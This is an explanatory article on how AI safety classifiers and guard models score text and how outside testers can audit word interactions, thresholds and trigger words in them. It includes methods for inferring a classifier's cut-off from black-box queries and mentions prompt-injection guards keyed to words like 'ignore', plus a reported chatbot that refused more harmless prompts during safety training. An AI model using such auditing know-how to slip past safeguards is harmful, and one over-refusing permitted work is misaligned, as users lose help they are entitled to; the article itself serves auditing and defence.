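# Word Interactions in Safety Classifier Decisions and How to Audit Them

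## Safety classifiers and how outsiders test them

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels text as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Social networks run classifiers on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and answers. The policy may forbid threats, hate speech, help with weapons, or anything else the operator wants to exclude. When a classifier flags a text as not allowed, the social network may remove the post, or the chatbot may leave the question unanswered.

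The same word can appear in both harmless and alarming texts. A programmer who types "kill the process" wants to stop a frozen program, while someone who types "kill the neighbour" may be talking about murder. A good classifier allows the first phrase and flags the second, so its decision can't depend on "kill" alone. In an interaction, the weight of "kill" also changes with the word that follows it. Whether this happens is a separate question that is harder to answer from outside.

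OpenAI's engineers ran into this problem while building the company's moderation system. Markov, Zhang et al. (2023) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that colleagues trying to trip up the model found it gave high hate and violence scores to texts containing words such as "black". The team wanted the model to flag "I hate black people!" but not "I hate black cats!" The right label can also depend on where a sentence appears. Their policy counts "I will kill you" as violence, though the same line in a novel may be unobjectionable.

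### From text to action

When a user types "kill the process", a safety classifier typically starts by gathering the text it has to judge, which may include more than those words. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's language models, the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A sentence in an attached file can therefore trigger a block.

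Next the program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A neural network transforms these lists layer by layer, and the intermediate results are called activations. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the activations at one token also depend on other tokens. By the middle of the network, the activations at "process" already depend on the "kill" before it.

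The network then reduces all this to a score, often one for each category of harm. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe the calculation for their own small classifier. For each category, the network produces a raw number called the logit, which can be any positive or negative number or zero. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit z to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −3 becomes 0.05.

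A score is not yet a decision. For that the operator needs a threshold, the cut-off above which the classifier flags a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule for Google DeepMind's classifiers as

flag the text if σ(f(X) + b) > τ,

where X stands for the activations, f for the calculation the classifier performs on them, b for a constant learned in training, and τ for the threshold. Say that "kill the process" scores 0.30 and "kill the neighbour" 0.80 (invented numbers). A threshold of 0.5 separates the two correctly. At 0.2 the classifier flags both, at 0.9 neither, and nothing about its reading of the words has changed.

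Operators choose thresholds in different ways. Zaratiana and colleagues keep 0.5 for every harm category. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of the two kinds of error on a separate set of prompts, counting wrongly flagged harmless prompts more heavily. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tuned several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A score of 0.6 from one system therefore can't be compared with a score of 0.6 from another.

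The operator also decides what happens after a flag. When a check on Fable 5 flags a request, Claude by default re-runs it on a less capable Opus model and shows the user a notice. On Opus 5 and 5.5, the result depends on the category. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some cybersecurity requests go to an older model, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright.

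A flag may also just trigger a second classifier. Kramár and colleagues tested such a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a slower language model judges the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model produced fewer errors than using either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. This setup complicates testing for outsiders, because the decision they see may come from either of two systems that respond differently to the same words.

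### Kinds of classifier

The simplest safety classifier is the keyword filter, which checks a text for words and phrases on a list. Amazon still offers one in Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safety tools for companies that build on language models. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can enter up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches. It can block the text or only report the match, and it gives no score. A filter with "kill" on its list will also flag a programmer who asks how to kill a process, while one that lists only "kill the neighbour" will miss "kill my neighbour".

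Trained moderation services learn from examples that people have labelled. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes one that developers can use for free. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. The guide gives the example of a still from a war film, which is flagged for violence with a score of 0.86 but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic reason to block. This type of service is not given the policy it enforces. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, it has to infer the policy from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common.

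Google's Perspective API, a similar classifier that rates how toxic a comment is, has been a standard tool in research on online abuse. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the last day of service will be 31 December 2026. It offers no help with moving to a replacement.

A guard model is a language model trained to act as a safety classifier for another model's inputs or outputs. Many guard models take the policy as part of their input. One is Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the model. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the operator writes the policy as a question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and supplies the text to judge. The model produces one logit for "yes" and one for "no", and the score is e^yes / (e^yes + e^no).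 For example, logits of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.88. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reads a written policy, but reasons in words before giving its conclusion. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

The last kind, the probe, is a small classifier that takes the chatbot's own activations as input. The chatbot already computes these when it reads the prompt, so the probe adds very little computation. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic uses one on Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole system requires about 1% extra computation.

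A probe produces a number at each token, and its designers must choose how to combine these numbers into a score for the whole text. If they average over the text, a harmful sentence in a long document may barely raise the score. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried designs that keep only the highest value. But an extreme value at one token can then get the whole exchange flagged, so Cunningham and colleagues average over a short run of neighbouring tokens during training.

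### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call these two problems over-moderation and under-moderation. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

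Percentages can mislead here because harmful texts are rare. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, Markov and colleagues found content about self-harm in only 0.04%. Take 100,000 prompts with that share, and a made-up classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 36 | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
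| Harmless | 100 (false positives) | 99,860 | 99,960 |
| Total | 136 | 99,864 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is only 100 out of 99,960, but nearly three out of four flags are on harmless prompts. Even at 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic says its newer system refuses harmless queries, the table would show 50 wrong flags and 36 right ones. Company announcements usually give the share of harmless prompts that are flagged, which comes from a row of the table, but someone who has just received a flag cares about the share of flags that are wrong, which comes from a column.

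The rates also don't show which harmless texts are flagged. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because attackers' requests closely resemble those of people who defend computer systems. In such a field, false positives mostly affect people who use its vocabulary in their work.

### What a tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines the terms auditors use for their access to a system. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, and white-box access opens all of them, including the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three and covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Two newer works, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Actionable Meta-Requirements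 for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), use much the same scheme.

The scheme fits classifiers a little awkwardly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places classifier responses under grey-box access, which makes sense if the thing under test is a chatbot and the classifier is hidden behind it. For a customer of a moderation service, though, the classifier's response is simply the output. It is more practical to ask what comes back after a query:

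| What the tester sees | Example | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | A Fable 5 user who gets a notice that the model has switched | Which texts cross the threshold |
| Score | A developer who uses OpenAI's moderation service | How far a change of wording moves a text, even if the decision stays the same |
| Weights and activations | Anyone who downloads Shieldstral; Google's own staff for the Gemini probes | How the score comes about inside the network |

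Testers can detect much more when they see a classifier's scores as well as its decisions. If adding a word raises a text's score from 0.10 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, a tester who sees only decisions will record no effect.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum called *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user complained that the service returns scores but not the cut-off for flagging, and asked the company to publish it. A tester can narrow down the cut-off for a category by finding the highest score that draws no flag and the lowest that does. That estimate may go out of date because OpenAI, which plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, can change it in ways that don't affect a downloaded guard model. OpenAI warns that policies built on the service's scores may need recalibrating.

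Most outsiders have only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even this depends on the developer's discretion. The method in *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an audit of cloud moderation services, needs only limited black-box access, because academics and civil society groups usually test such services uninvited. Hartmann and colleagues later sent five million queries to five commercial services, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

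### The word-list audit

The simplest test an outsider can run is a word-list audit. The tester submits terms from a prepared list, alone or in fixed templates, and records which ones the classifier flags. This works even when the tester sees only the classifier's decision.

1. The auditor draws up the list. It might hold names of religious and ethnic groups, slurs, names of drugs and diseases, or technical words with a violent ring, such as "kill" and "execute".
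2. The auditor decides how to present the terms. Each can go in alone, or into a carrier text, a sentence with a gap such as "Tell me about ___." Every term gets the same carriers.
3. A script submits every combination and stores the decision, the score if there is one, the date and the version of the classifier. A thousand terms in five carriers make 5,000 queries. At the limits that Hartmann and colleagues list, that takes about 83 minutes on Perspective, which allows one query per second, and a little over three minutes on OpenAI's service, which allows 25.
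4. The auditor works out how often each term drew a flag and compares groups of terms, for instance the names of different religions.
5. Harmless terms with high flag rates go into the report as suspected trigger words, meaning words that tend to raise a classifier's score even in harmless text.

Markov and colleagues write that earlier versions of OpenAI's model classified the two words "black women", followed by a full stop, as hateful with high confidence.

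## What it means for word effects not to add up

Markov and colleagues' finding about "black women" doesn't show which word raised the score. Perhaps "black" raised it and "women" did nothing, or perhaps neither had much effect without the other. To find out, a tester also has to score a text with only "black", one with only "women", and one with neither. The arithmetic for comparing these scores comes from statistics and game theory.

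### The interaction contrast

A score is additive if each word contributes a fixed amount to it, whatever the other words are. In an invented example, a classifier scores a carrier text at 10 points, the same text with "kill" added at 30, and the text with "neighbour" added at 15. "Kill" contributes 20 points and "neighbour" 5, so an additive classifier would score the text with both words at 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 points. If the classifier scores it at 80 instead, the extra 45 points are the interaction between the two words.

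For any two words A and B, the interaction contrast is

f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither),

where f is the score. Here it comes to 80 − 30 − 15 + 10 = 45. The last term may look odd, but both of the subtracted scores include the carrier text's own 10 points, so the formula adds one lot back.

The same four scores also show how one word's effect changes with the other. "Kill" adds 65 points when "neighbour" is present and 20 when it isn't, a difference of 45 again. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) note in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that if two words don't interact, adding one has the same influence with or without the other, so the contrast is zero. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) call the interaction positive if one word's presence increases the other's contribution, and negative if it reduces it.

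A measured contrast is specific to its carrier text. For example, "kill" and "neighbour" may interact strongly in a threat but hardly at all in a sentence about a neighbour's cat that kills mice.

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of this contrast, ignoring its sign, in two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The contrast was larger for words that stood close together, and often larger for words within a fixed expression such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from its parts. These models predict missing or upcoming words and don't judge harm, but guard models are language models too, so we would expect a similar pattern in them.

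### More than two words

Sometimes three or four words have to come together before a text becomes alarming. The Möbius transform extends the contrast to a set of any size. Write v(T) for the score of the text when only the words in T are present. The part of the score that belongs to a set S as a whole is

m(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T).

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and the sum runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set ∅ and S itself. A subset's term has a plus sign if the subset omits an even number of the words in S, and a minus sign if it omits an odd number.

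For a single word the formula gives m(A) = v(A) − v(∅), the effect of adding that word to the carrier text. For two words it gives the interaction contrast. For three it gives

v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅),

which is what remains after subtracting everything that the single words and the pairs account for. Game theorists, who think of players where a tester thinks of words, call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend. The contrast is the dividend of a two-player group, as *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) points out, and so it doesn't matter which of the two comes first.

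In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) applied the transform to a version of BERT that judges whether film reviews are favourable. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the terms for "never" and "fails" are both strongly negative, but the term for the pair is strongly positive. All the terms add up to 0.98, a clearly favourable score. Without "never", every term that includes it drops out, and the others add up to −0.96. No fixed weight for "never" can describe this, because the word lowers the score by itself but raises it next to "fails".

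The score for any selection of words is always the sum of m over all subsets of that selection. A sentence of n words has 2^n masked versions, and the terms reproduce the score of every one exactly. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use this property to study current language models. Their introductory example is "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" jointly mean a beginner. The same identity holds for a list of random numbers, so it doesn't show that the terms are faithful to the model's internal logic, although Qin and colleagues treat it as a theoretical guarantee of this. Their experiments are better evidence, because the largest 3 to 5% of the terms reproduced the models' scores with very little error, which wouldn't happen with random numbers.

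In the same experiments, small changes to the wording could change the terms substantially. Qin and colleagues took a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs and changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding template. The term for "lay" and "eggs" stayed close to 0.6, but the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's final answer stayed the same, most of the large terms changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. A classifier may therefore reach the same decision on two texts through quite different interactions.

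The full transform also requires many scores, about a million for twenty words. Random errors grow as well. If every score has an independent error of the same typical size, a two-word contrast has twice that error, and a four-word term, which combines 16 scores, has four times that error. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform failed in practice because the transform amplified noise, and uses a Fourier transform instead.

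### Three rules for two words

The sign of a contrast is easy to misread. To see why, count a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, and take three simple rules that a classifier might follow:

| Rule | Possible words A and B | Neither | A | B | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | "kill", "neighbour" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either word enough | "murder", "strangle" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
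| B cancels A | "kill", "process" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Under the first rule, neither word has an effect alone, and the classifier flags a text only when both appear. A word-list audit that submits "kill" and "neighbour" separately will therefore find nothing.

If either word is enough to flag a text, the contrast is −1, even though neither word makes the text safer. "Murder" alone triggers the flag, so adding "strangle" changes nothing. Adding the words' separate effects would give a score of 2, but the actual score is 1, and the contrast is the difference. Keyword filters work like this because one match is enough to block a text.

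The contrast is also −1 if "process" cancels "kill". A word-list audit will report "kill" as a trigger word, which is correct for the word alone but not when a programmer writes "kill the process". Since two rules with such different practical effects give the same contrast, a tester should publish all four results as well as the contrast.

### The same scores on different scales

So far the word "score" has covered points, logits and yes-or-no decisions alike. The contrast can change completely from one to another. Take a classifier that gives a harmless carrier text a logit of −4. Adding either of two words raises the logit by 2, and adding both raises it by 4:

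| Scale | Neither | A | B | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability (sigmoid of the logit) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Flag at a threshold of 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The words' effects add exactly in the logit but not in the probability, because the sigmoid function is nearly flat at the ends and steep in the middle. Raising the logit from −4 to −2 increases the probability by only 0.10, but raising it from −2 to 0 increases the probability by 0.38. The threshold exaggerates this further, so judging by its decisions alone, the classifier seems to require both words.

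In a more alarming carrier text, with a logit of 0 before either word is added, the same two words give logits of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so their effects still add exactly. But the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and their contrast is −0.28. A tester who looks only at probabilities would conclude that the words reinforce each other in the first text and weaken each other in this one, though each word adds 2 to the logit in both texts.

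Other interactions appear on both the logit and probability scales. Suppose the logits in the harmless carrier text are −4 with neither word, −2 with either word alone and +2 with both. The contrast is now 2 on the logit scale and about 0.66 on the probability scale. Some part of the network responds to the pair, beyond what it adds for each word.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. In one of their examples, a study of lung cancer, people who only smoked had 21.7 times the risk of people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos. People exposed only to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times. If the extra risks added up, the last figure would be 30.9, and if the relative risks multiplied, it would be 221.3. The interaction is therefore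 positive on the ordinary scale, though small enough to be chance, and clearly negative on a logarithmic scale.

No rescaling can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect. In another of their examples, women of normal weight who had used a certain hormone treatment had more endometrial cancer than those who hadn't, while obese women who had used it had less. Word effects can reverse too. Adding "never" to "I will hurt you" ought to lower a violence score, but adding it to "You are safe here" may well raise it. On any scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones, the first change would still be a fall and the second a rise.

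By this strict standard, even the interaction in the logits −4, −2, −2 and +2 is removable, since a scale that compressed the upper end enough would make the effects additive. But nobody would use such a scale for any other reason, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against achieving additivity with a scale that is hard to interpret. They choose the scale according to its purpose. The ordinary scale is right for deciding whether asbestos workers need special help to stop smoking, because that decision depends on the number of extra cancers.

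The logit is usually the best scale for studying how a classifier combines words, because the sigmoid only converts a result the network has already computed. Kang, Butler and colleagues measure interactions on the logit in their sentiment test, and Qin and colleagues do the same with the probability of a correct answer. Singhvi and colleagues converted the logits to probabilities first, so some of the interaction they found may come from the conversion. However, only the decision matters to a person whose message has been blocked.

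The scale also affects methods that divide a score among single words. Shapley values, for example, average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) calculated them for a two-input model that is additive in its logit. Each input's share depended only on its own value on the logit scale, but also on the other input's value on the probability scale. For yes-or-no decisions, the share jumped at the threshold. Which input mattered more could also depend on the scale.

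A tester who receives scores can convert them back to logits if the service used a sigmoid. The logit is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a score of 0.12 corresponds to about −2. Rounding makes the conversion imprecise for low scores. A score rounded to 0.02 may correspond to any logit between roughly −4.2 and −3.7, and a score rounded to 0.00 has no usable logit.

### What decisions alone can reveal

With a probability threshold of 0.4, a classifier with logits of −4, −2, −2 and 0 flags only the pair, and so does one with logits of −4, −2, −2 and +2. An auditor who sees only the decisions gets the same four results from both, and can't tell whether the words interact inside the score or their separate effects merely add up to enough to cross the threshold.

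The other two rules in the earlier table can also come from additive scores. If the logits stay at −4, −2, −2 and 0 but the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.1, either word alone is enough for a flag. This changes the contrast between decisions from +1 to −1 without changing the network. Cancellation occurs if "kill" raises the logit by 4 and "process" lowers it by 3. With the threshold back at 0.4, "kill" alone brings the logit to 0 and triggers a flag, but the two words together bring it only to −3 and don't.

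A carrier text can be tested with neither word, with word A, with word B and with both, and the four results can form 16 patterns of flags. An additive score with a threshold can produce 14 of them. In one of the other two, each word draws a flag alone, but the pair and the bare carrier text don't. In the other, the pair and the bare carrier text are flagged, but neither word is flagged alone. Only these two patterns prove that the score isn't additive.

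Testing words in more carrier texts gives the auditor a better chance of detecting an interaction from decisions alone. If a score is additive, the order of words by contribution is the same in every text. Suppose a classifier flags "I'm going to kill two models at sunset" but allows "I'm going to shoot two models at sunset", which sounds like a photographer. If the score is additive, "kill" must contribute more than "shoot". Suppose the classifier also flags "My dad is going to shoot me" but allows "My dad is going to kill me". Then "shoot" must contribute more than "kill". No additive score can satisfy both conditions, so the auditor has demonstrated an interaction without seeing any scores.

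This test works only if all the flags come from the same category and the same classifier. A service with separate scores for hate and violence may flag one word for hate and another for violence, and in a cascade one of the sentences may have gone to the second classifier. Finding no such reversal doesn't settle whether the word effects add up. Counting blocks over many carrier texts doesn't settle it either, because a block rate is an average of decisions made at a threshold.

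The two explanations have similar consequences for the person who gets flagged. If only the pair crosses the threshold, an audit of single words will clear both of them, and a notice that blames one word will mislead, because removing the other would also have lifted the flag. But only an additive score lets someone who sees logits measure each word once and calculate the result for any combination. If the words interact inside the score, the combinations have to be tested separately.

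### Ways of leaving a word out

Every contrast compares a word's presence with its absence, but a sentence with a word missing isn't always a sentence. A tester can delete the word, mask it with a placeholder, or replace it with another word. Here are four versions of the same test on "kill the neighbour", with invented logits:

| Method | Both words | "Kill" only | "Neighbour" only | Neither | Contrast |
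|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | "kill the neighbour": 1 | "kill the": −1 | "the neighbour": −5 | "the": −5 | 2 |
| Mask | "kill the neighbour": 1 | "kill the [MASK]": 0 | "[MASK] the neighbour": −4 | "[MASK] the [MASK]": −2 | 3 |
| Replace with "greet" and "process" | "kill the neighbour": 1 | "kill the process": −3 | "greet the neighbour": −5 | "greet the process": −5 | 4 |
| Replace with "greet" and "president" | "kill the neighbour": 1 | "kill the president": 2 | "greet the neighbour": −5 | "greet the president": −5 | −1 |

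The contrast ranges from 4 to −1, even though the text under investigation and its score are the same in every row, because the stand-in changes what the test measures. Using "process" shows how much more "kill" matters with a neighbour than with a computer program, while using "president" shows whether a neighbour is a more alarming target than a head of state.

Deleting words leaves fragments that few people would write. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in language models, instead replaces identity terms with a neutral placeholder, repeated as needed to keep the number of tokens the same. It avoids deletion because deletion alters the syntax, and it avoids swapping in another identity term because the new term brings in its own attribute.

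Replacing words with a placeholder can also create inputs unlike any in the classifier's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier trained only on single words. Masking the word leaves only "[MASK]", which never occurred in training, so the score depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Every word's measured effect depends on that score.

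Hase and colleagues also removed the same randomly chosen tokens in five ways and compared how often BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, still gave the right answer. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10 percentage points less accurate when they replaced a token's numbers with zeros than when they used the mask token. RoBERTa was up to 5 points less accurate when they deleted tokens than when they blocked the network's attention to them. The gaps almost disappeared in models whose training included incomplete texts, but an outside auditor can't retrain the classifier.

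Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study how placeholders push predictions in a consistent direction. In their main example, an image classifier detects a brain tumour but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. For medical exam questions, they replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS" and reduced the bias by training a small correction on the model's logits.

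The contrast partly corrects for this error. If each placeholder raises the logit by 1, the two texts with one word missing together subtract 2 from the contrast and the text with both words missing adds 2, so the error cancels out. In the table, however, one placeholder raises the logit by 1 compared with deletion and two raise it by 3, so the contrast is 3 instead of 2. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on the share of the input they remove, so the errors are unlikely to cancel exactly.

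The result of masking a word also depends on when a tester masks it. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compares deleting a word from the text with masking it after a network has processed the sentence. The two methods agreed moderately on how strong a sentiment was and only weakly on the probability of its category. When the word was masked after processing, the remaining positions still carried information about it. The same would apply to a probe, because the activations at "neighbour" already depend on "kill".

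Replacing a word at least keeps the text readable. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) study how single words make language models refuse requests. They append a harm word such as "bomb" to a prompt and compare the result with the same prompt followed by a neutral word of equal length, such as "garden". Both versions end in a stray word, so the comparison removes the effect of adding one.

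Users of a commercial moderation service can usually send only ordinary text. If they type "[MASK]", the classifier may treat it as literal letters and brackets. That leaves testers with deleting a word or replacing it. If they replace it, they can repeat the test with several neutral words to see whether the contrast keeps its sign.

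## Why some classifiers follow single words and others follow combinations

A keyword filter's design makes it react to "kill" the same way in every text. A transformer can treat the word differently next to "process" than next to "neighbour", but whether it does depends on its training.

### How a transformer combines words

Each transformer layer works in two steps. In the first, called attention, every position in the text collects information from other positions. The network scores how relevant each of them is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the information.

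This averaging alone makes word effects non-additive. In an invented example with one number per word, "kill" has relevance 3 and content 4, "the" has relevance 1 and content 0, and "neighbour" has relevance 1 and content 2. The average is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 3 for "kill the", 1 for "the neighbour", and 0 for "the" alone. If the effects were additive, the average for "kill the neighbour" would be 3 + 1 − 0 = 4. It is actually (12 + 0 + 2) / 5 = 2.8, because each added word reduces the other words' share of the total relevance. In a real network the relevances change too, since the relevance of "neighbour" to "kill" depends on both words.

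In the second step, a small network at each position computes weighted sums of the collected numbers and replaces any negative sum z with zero, written max(0, z). Suppose attention has brought two numbers to the same position: a, which is 1 if the text contains a violent verb, and b, which is 1 if it mentions a person. The unit max(0, a + b − 1) gives 0 for either alone and 1 for both, so it requires both. If c is 1 for a computing term, the unit max(0, a − c) gives 1 for "kill" and 0 for "kill the process", because the computing term cancels the violent verb. Many transformers use a smoother function than max(0, z), with much the same effect. These interactions arise before any sigmoid or threshold.

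The input to GLiGuard, a small classifier built by Zaratiana and colleagues, begins with a list of harm categories, each preceded by a marker. Attention connects every marker with every word of the text. The classifier then calculates the logit for violence from the numbers at the violence marker, which depend on the whole text. Those numbers also depend on the other categories in the list, so adding a category may slightly change the scores for the rest.

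GLiGuard reads in both directions, but most guard models are built on chatbots, which read from left to right. When such a model processes "kill" in "kill the process", it hasn't reached "process" yet. This isn't a problem if the model classifies the text at the end, but if a probe keeps only the highest value at any token, later words can't lower a high value at "kill".

### Why a linear probe isn't additive in words

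The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results:

logit = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. This formula is additive in the activations, but the activations themselves aren't additive in the words. Let x₁ be 1 if the text contains a violent verb, and let x₂ be the unit from above that responds only to a violent verb together with a person. With b = −4, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5, the probe gives these logits:

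| Words present | x₁ | x₂ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| "kill" | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| "neighbour" | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The interaction contrast is 2 + 3 + 4 − 4 = 5. All of it comes from x₂, which has a contrast of 1 and a weight of 5. In general, the contrast of the logit is the weighted sum of the contrasts of the activations, so a linear probe can only pass on interactions that the network has already formed.

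The probe's weights determine which word interactions in the activations affect its output. A second probe on the same activations, with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0, would respond to "kill" regardless of the surrounding words. The activations contain the information needed to tell a threat from a software problem, but only the first probe uses it.

### Rules that join several decisions

Some classifiers make several decisions about a text and combine them with a rule, which can create further interactions. GLiGuard decides whether a prompt is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves, and which of 11 known strategies for tricking a chatbot it uses. By default it flags the prompt if the first decision is "unsafe" or the second names any kind of harm, so the second decision can add a flag but can't remove one.

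To see what "or" does, take two invented classifiers with additive logits, one for sexual content and one for fraud. Each flags a text if its logit is above 0:

| Words present | Sexual content | Fraud | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −2 | No |
| "strip" | 2 | −4 | Yes |
| "wire" | −5 | 1 | Yes |
| "strip the wire" | −1 | −1 | No |

This is one of the two patterns of flags that a single additive score with a threshold cannot produce, but two such scores joined by "or" can produce it.

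Zaratiana and colleagues also measured how their rule affects the F1 score, which penalizes both false positives and false negatives. Compared with the safety decision alone, the default rule raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7 on a set of plainly harmful prompts but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation test set. Adding the third decision lowered F1 on the OpenAI set further, to 66.9, because it produced more false positives on borderline prompts.

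Another of GLiGuard's rules makes categories depend on each other. The list of harm categories includes "benign", and if nothing on the list reaches 0.5, the classifier picks whatever scores highest. A text that scores 0.30 for violence therefore gets a flag if it scores 0.25 for "benign", but not if it scores 0.90. This means a word can trigger a flag by lowering the "benign" score, without raising any harm score.

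*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model that cuts long inputs into overlapping windows, judges each separately, and flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. This rule adds another "or" to the decision. If each window of a harmless document had a 0.1% chance of a false positive, and the errors were independent, a document of 20 windows would have about a 2% chance of being flagged. The model also judges each window without context from the rest of the text, so a title page that identifies the text as a novel can't affect how it judges a threat in chapter ten.

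### Why classifiers learn shortcuts

GLiGuard flagged the harmless question "I can also charge people for a newsletter?" as non-violent crime, along with the sentence "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially." Zaratiana and colleagues blame the words "charge" and "burn it down", but they didn't test this by replacing them. The network could have learned to combine "charge" with "newsletter" but apparently hadn't.

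A shortcut is a surface feature that a classifier relies on because it correlated with the label in training, though it doesn't determine harm. Suppose 1,000 training texts contain the word "ignore" and 990 of them are attacks. A classifier that uses only this word can label all 1,000 texts as attacks and be right 99% of the time, which corresponds to a logit of ln(990/10) ≈ 4.6. Using the words around "ignore" could improve its accuracy on only the ten harmless texts.

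Researchers give different explanations for why classifiers learn shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that a model learns a surface feature when that feature carries much more information about the label than the writer's intent does. Taken literally, this can't happen if the labels are correct, because intent then fully determines the label.

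Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a more plausible explanation in *DeShortcut-Align*. A model learns simple features first, and once these produce nearly perfect results, few errors remain for it to learn anything subtler from. They followed a chatbot during safety training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Between steps 40 and 100, the reward was already close to its maximum, but the chatbot refused more and more harmless prompts. After step 100, the training signal became very weak. This timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the chatbot was learning words.

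### Evidence from prompt guards

Much of the early evidence comes from prompt guards, classifiers that detect prompt injection, meaning text that tries to make a chatbot disregard its instructions. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and in ordinary prompts and settled on 113 words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They then had a language model write 339 harmless prompts, each containing one to three of these words. Here is how often four open prompt guards correctly let harmless prompts through:

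| Prompt guard | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 26.82% | 0.88% |
| Deepset | 34.06% | 5.31% |
| Fmops | 34.63% | 5.60% |
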